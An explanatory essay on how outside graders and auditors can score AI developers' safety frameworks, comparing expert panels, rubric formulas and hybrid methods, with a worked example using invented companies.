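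Illinois also has rules to protect the auditor's independence. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid.

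AI developers have a similar motive to choose a mild auditor, since Cooley warns them that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. But they may have few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

### The GovAI rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) presents a rubric from the research organisation GovAI for governments, academics and civil society groups. The rubric has 21 indicators under seven criteria, and audits are one of three ways to apply it.

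| Category | Criterion | Indicators | What graders consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | 3 | Whether evidence and expert opinion suggest that the framework would keep risks acceptable |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | 4 | Whether it has safety margins and backups in case a measure fails |
| Adherence | Feasibility | 3 | Whether the company has the skills and resources to do what it promises |
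| Adherence | Compliance | 4 | Whether staff have clear duties, reasons to perform them and someone checking |
| Adherence | Empowerment | 2 | Whether safety staff have the resources they need and protection from interference |
| Assurance | Transparency | 3 | Whether the commitments are clear, complete and explained |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | 2 | Whether outsiders review the framework and audit its use |

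Graders give each criterion one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. The grade descriptions are the same for all seven criteria, so they give graders much less guidance than SaferAI's anchors do. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and that the rubric gives some idea of what a company should improve but not how.

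They advise against combining the seven grades into one. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, but on the US grade-point scale its average would be 2.86, a B-. For graders who want a total anyway, a footnote suggests multiplying the three categories:

total = (weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

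Multiplying the scores stops good marks elsewhere from making up for a zero. But the weights in this formula can't change the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise each score to the power of its weight. Suppose one company scores 0.5 for effectiveness and 0.8 for adherence, a second scores 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.5 for adherence, and both score 0.8 for assurance. They tie under the published formula, whatever the weights are. If the grader squares effectiveness, the second company leads by 0.26 to 0.16.

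A survey is the least demanding way to apply the rubric. Independent experts grade each criterion, preferably with reasons, and the organisers report the average and the spread. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung would like more than 20 participants but suspect that few surveys could recruit that many. Each participant would have to give 84 grades to cover twelve frameworks. If each framework took two hours, 20 people would need 480 hours in total. They would also have to guess some answers, because public documents reveal little about whether safety staff can resist pressure from a product team.

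A Delphi study adds feedback and at least one more round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to disagree with famous colleagues, and for those colleagues to change their minds.

In the GovAI version, participants also discuss their grades in a workshop between rounds. This helps them catch facts they missed, but it removes much of their anonymity, and they may follow the leading experts instead of the best arguments. The organisers could avoid this by holding the discussion anonymously in writing. A workshop is also hard to schedule, and a three-hour one covering twelve frameworks would leave 15 minutes for each.

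There is some evidence that the extra rounds help. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed 16 comparisons of Delphi groups with simple averages of individual answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and tied in two.

An audit is the most expensive option. Auditors read confidential documents, interview staff and may watch safety tests. According to Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, this access is particularly useful for judging credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which are four of the seven criteria. However, the company must cooperate, and auditors will probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, so readers may see less of their reasoning than they would in a survey.

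Nobody appears to have published grades for real companies using this rubric. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung illustrate it with five hypothetical frameworks, and only four companies had published real ones at the time. Illinois auditors could be the first to use part of it, because they must assess whether a company's senior staff have the authority to carry out its framework, which closely matches the empowerment criterion.

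### Formulas and expert judgment

Either experts or a formula can combine a rubric's separate marks into a total, no matter who applies the rubric. Psychologists have compared these two methods for 70 years, and formulas have usually done at least as well as experts.

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting things like whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did as well as the experts or better in all but one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. The gap is larger in hiring, where Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found in 2013 that formulas' ratings of job applicants correlated 0.44 with later job performance,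 compared with 0.28 when experts combined the same kind of information in their heads.

The formula can be simple. Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that a university admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave them. Adding up three facts about each applicant with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it.

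These studies can't show whether SaferAI's totals are more accurate than the panel's letter grades, because they checked predictions against a known outcome, such as whether a prisoner reoffended, and developer safety has no agreed outcome measure. The catastrophes that frameworks address haven't happened, companies may keep near misses secret, and experts disagree about whether some practices, such as releasing a model's weights, are dangerous.

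A formula always gives the same total for the same item scores, which is an advantage even without an outcome measure. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the past diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists, and the formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. It added no new knowledge, but it applied the psychologist's own weights consistently. A panelist's weights may also drift between the first company she grades and the ninth.

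Graders may soon have a partial outcome measure. Illinois audit reports will list each company's material deviations from its framework, so a grader could check whether companies that scored badly in 2027 later had more deviations. The test would be weak because it would cover only a handful of companies and because a company with a vague framework has less to deviate from.

### Three ways to combine them

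In the simplest hybrid, experts score each item and a formula combines the scores. The organisers write the items, anchors and weights before they collect any evidence. Each expert then scores every company on one item before starting the next, and the organisers average the experts' scores for each item and apply the weights. Experts therefore only score individual items, which Dawes thought they did well. The AI Safety Index already uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain. If it adopted this hybrid there, each panelist who grades that domain would have to give 36 marks instead of nine.

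A formula can't respond to a fact that its designer didn't foresee. Meehl's own example was a rule that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. A second hybrid therefore lets graders override the formula, within limits:

1. The organisers calculate the rubric total.
2. A grader who wants to change it names a fact that no item covers and proposes an adjustment no larger than a cap set in advance.
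3. The organisers check whether the same fact applies to any other company.
4. The other graders vote, and the organisers publish the reason and both scores.

Limits on overruling the rubric matter because experts see too many exceptions. In a 2018 study of 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who more often overruled the test results hired people who left sooner. If graders overrule a rubric twice for the same reason, the organisers should make that reason an item in the next edition.

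The third hybrid keeps an overall judgment but delays it. Panelists score each item separately and submit their scores. A day or so later, they review each company's scores and give it an overall grade, which the organisers publish beside the formula's total. Daniel Kahneman tried something similar in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. That rating predicted a soldier's performance about as well as the sum of the six trait ratings, and both predicted it much better than the free-form interviews the army had used before.

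A delayed judgment suits experts who don't trust any set of weights, but a panelist's opinion of a company can still influence the last step, and nothing limits how much it changes the grade. For a published index, combining the first two hybrids is probably better.

### A worked example

Suppose four graders assess three invented companies, Elm, Fir and Oak, on five equally weighted items. They score each item from 0 to 4, with a written anchor for every level, so one level on one item is worth 5 points out of 100. The organisers decide in advance that graders will discuss an item only if their scores for a company differ by two levels or more. They also decide that an override needs three of the four votes and can change a total by at most 10 points.

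The graders work separately. Each cell lists the scores of graders 1 to 4 in order.

| Item | Elm | Fir | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Testing by outsiders | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Promise to halt without safeguards | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
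| Promises kept last year | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Average total out of 100 | 68.75 | 65 | 27.5 |

Krippendorff's alpha for these 60 scores is 0.77, which is good enough for tentative conclusions but just short of the usual standard for firm ones. About a third of the disagreement comes from one cell, Elm's record on its promises, which is also the only one the graders have to discuss.

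The organisers circulate the reasons for those four scores without naming the graders. Graders 2 and 4 gave Elm a 1 because it had released a model without the test report it had promised. Graders 1 and 3, who had missed this, lower their scores from 3 to 2, but no further, because Elm did publish the report three weeks later. Graders 2 and 4 keep their 1s. Elm's total falls to 66.25, and the organisers keep a record of the remaining disagreement.

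Grader 4 then proposes an override because Elm's main outside tester belongs to Elm's largest investor, and the anchors for outside testing don't mention ownership. The override would take off 5 points, as if Elm had scored one level lower on that item. The organisers find no similar tie at Fir or Oak, three graders vote for it, and Elm's total drops to 61.25.

For comparison, suppose a separate panel of four reads the same evidence and gives each company one overall mark out of 100. Elm gets 80, 70, 75 and 55, an average of 70. Fir averages 55 and Oak 30. The plain rubric total uses grader 1's first scores, as if she had been the only grader.

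| Method | Elm | Fir | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain panel average | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| Plain rubric total, one scorer | 75 | 60 | 25 |
| Hybrid before the override | 66 | 65 | 28 |
| Hybrid, published score | 61 | 65 | 28 |
| Hybrid, published range | 55–65 | 60–70 | 25–30 |

The range runs from the lowest to the highest total that any one grader's final scores would give. Elm's totals include the 5-point deduction.

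Elm leads Fir by 15 points under both plain methods. Averaging four scorers instead of relying on one cuts the lead to about 4 points, and the discussion cuts it to about 1, before the override puts Fir ahead.

Suppose the panelist who gave Elm 55 had also noticed who owned the tester, and would otherwise have given it 75. Her objection would have lowered the panel's average by 5 points, the same amount that the override lowered the hybrid score. But readers of the panel's grade would see only a 70, and Elm wouldn't know that changing its tester might help.

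The organisers still shouldn't announce that Fir is safer than Elm, because the two ranges overlap and the order depends on the weights. If the promise to halt counted double, Elm would lead by 66 to 59, even after the override. Dawes found that equal weights work well, but that is mainly true when the items tend to rise and fall together, and Elm is much better at making promises than at keeping them. The only result the organisers can announce with confidence is that Oak comes last, as it does by a wide margin on every method.

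### What a grader should publish

A grader who wants outsiders to trust its results should publish at least the following:

1. The items, anchors and weights, and the date on which it fixed them. A panel without fixed weights should say so, and describe what each grade means.
2. The date on which it stopped collecting evidence, and an archived copy of every document it used.
3. The number of graders for each item or domain, and their financial and campaigning interests.
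4. How well the graders agreed before any discussion.
5. A reason for every score, with the passage or fact behind it.
6. A range for each company, and any change in rank or letter that would follow from leaving out one grader.
7. Every override, with its size, its reason and the score without it.
8. Changes to the items, graders or companies since the last edition, with an estimate of their effect.
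9. Corrections, and any reply from the companies.

AB 1405, a California bill, would place a similar requirement on professional AI auditors. According to a California Assembly analysis, an auditor would have to file a description of its procedures detailed enough for a third party to judge whether it follows accepted practice.

Most items on this list take little work, because the grader already has the information. Giving a reason for every score takes much more. A panel that can't do that could start with the grades that changed since the last edition, since companies and journalists will ask about those.

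Outsiders can see some signs that a grading system is not working well. If scores rise soon after a grader publishes its criteria, but companies keep breaking promises at the same rate, this suggests that companies are tailoring what they write to the criteria. A grader that reports only how much its experts agreed after discussion may be hiding their earlier disagreement. Changing the weights after the first scores come in is a bad sign, even when the new weights are sensible.

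It is normal for graders to override one or two rubric totals in an edition, but if they change half of them, they no longer trust the rubric and should rewrite it. If the overrides keep favoring the same company, an outsider should review them without seeing the company's name. If graders never override the rubric, it may be working well, or they may have stopped looking for anything it doesn't cover.
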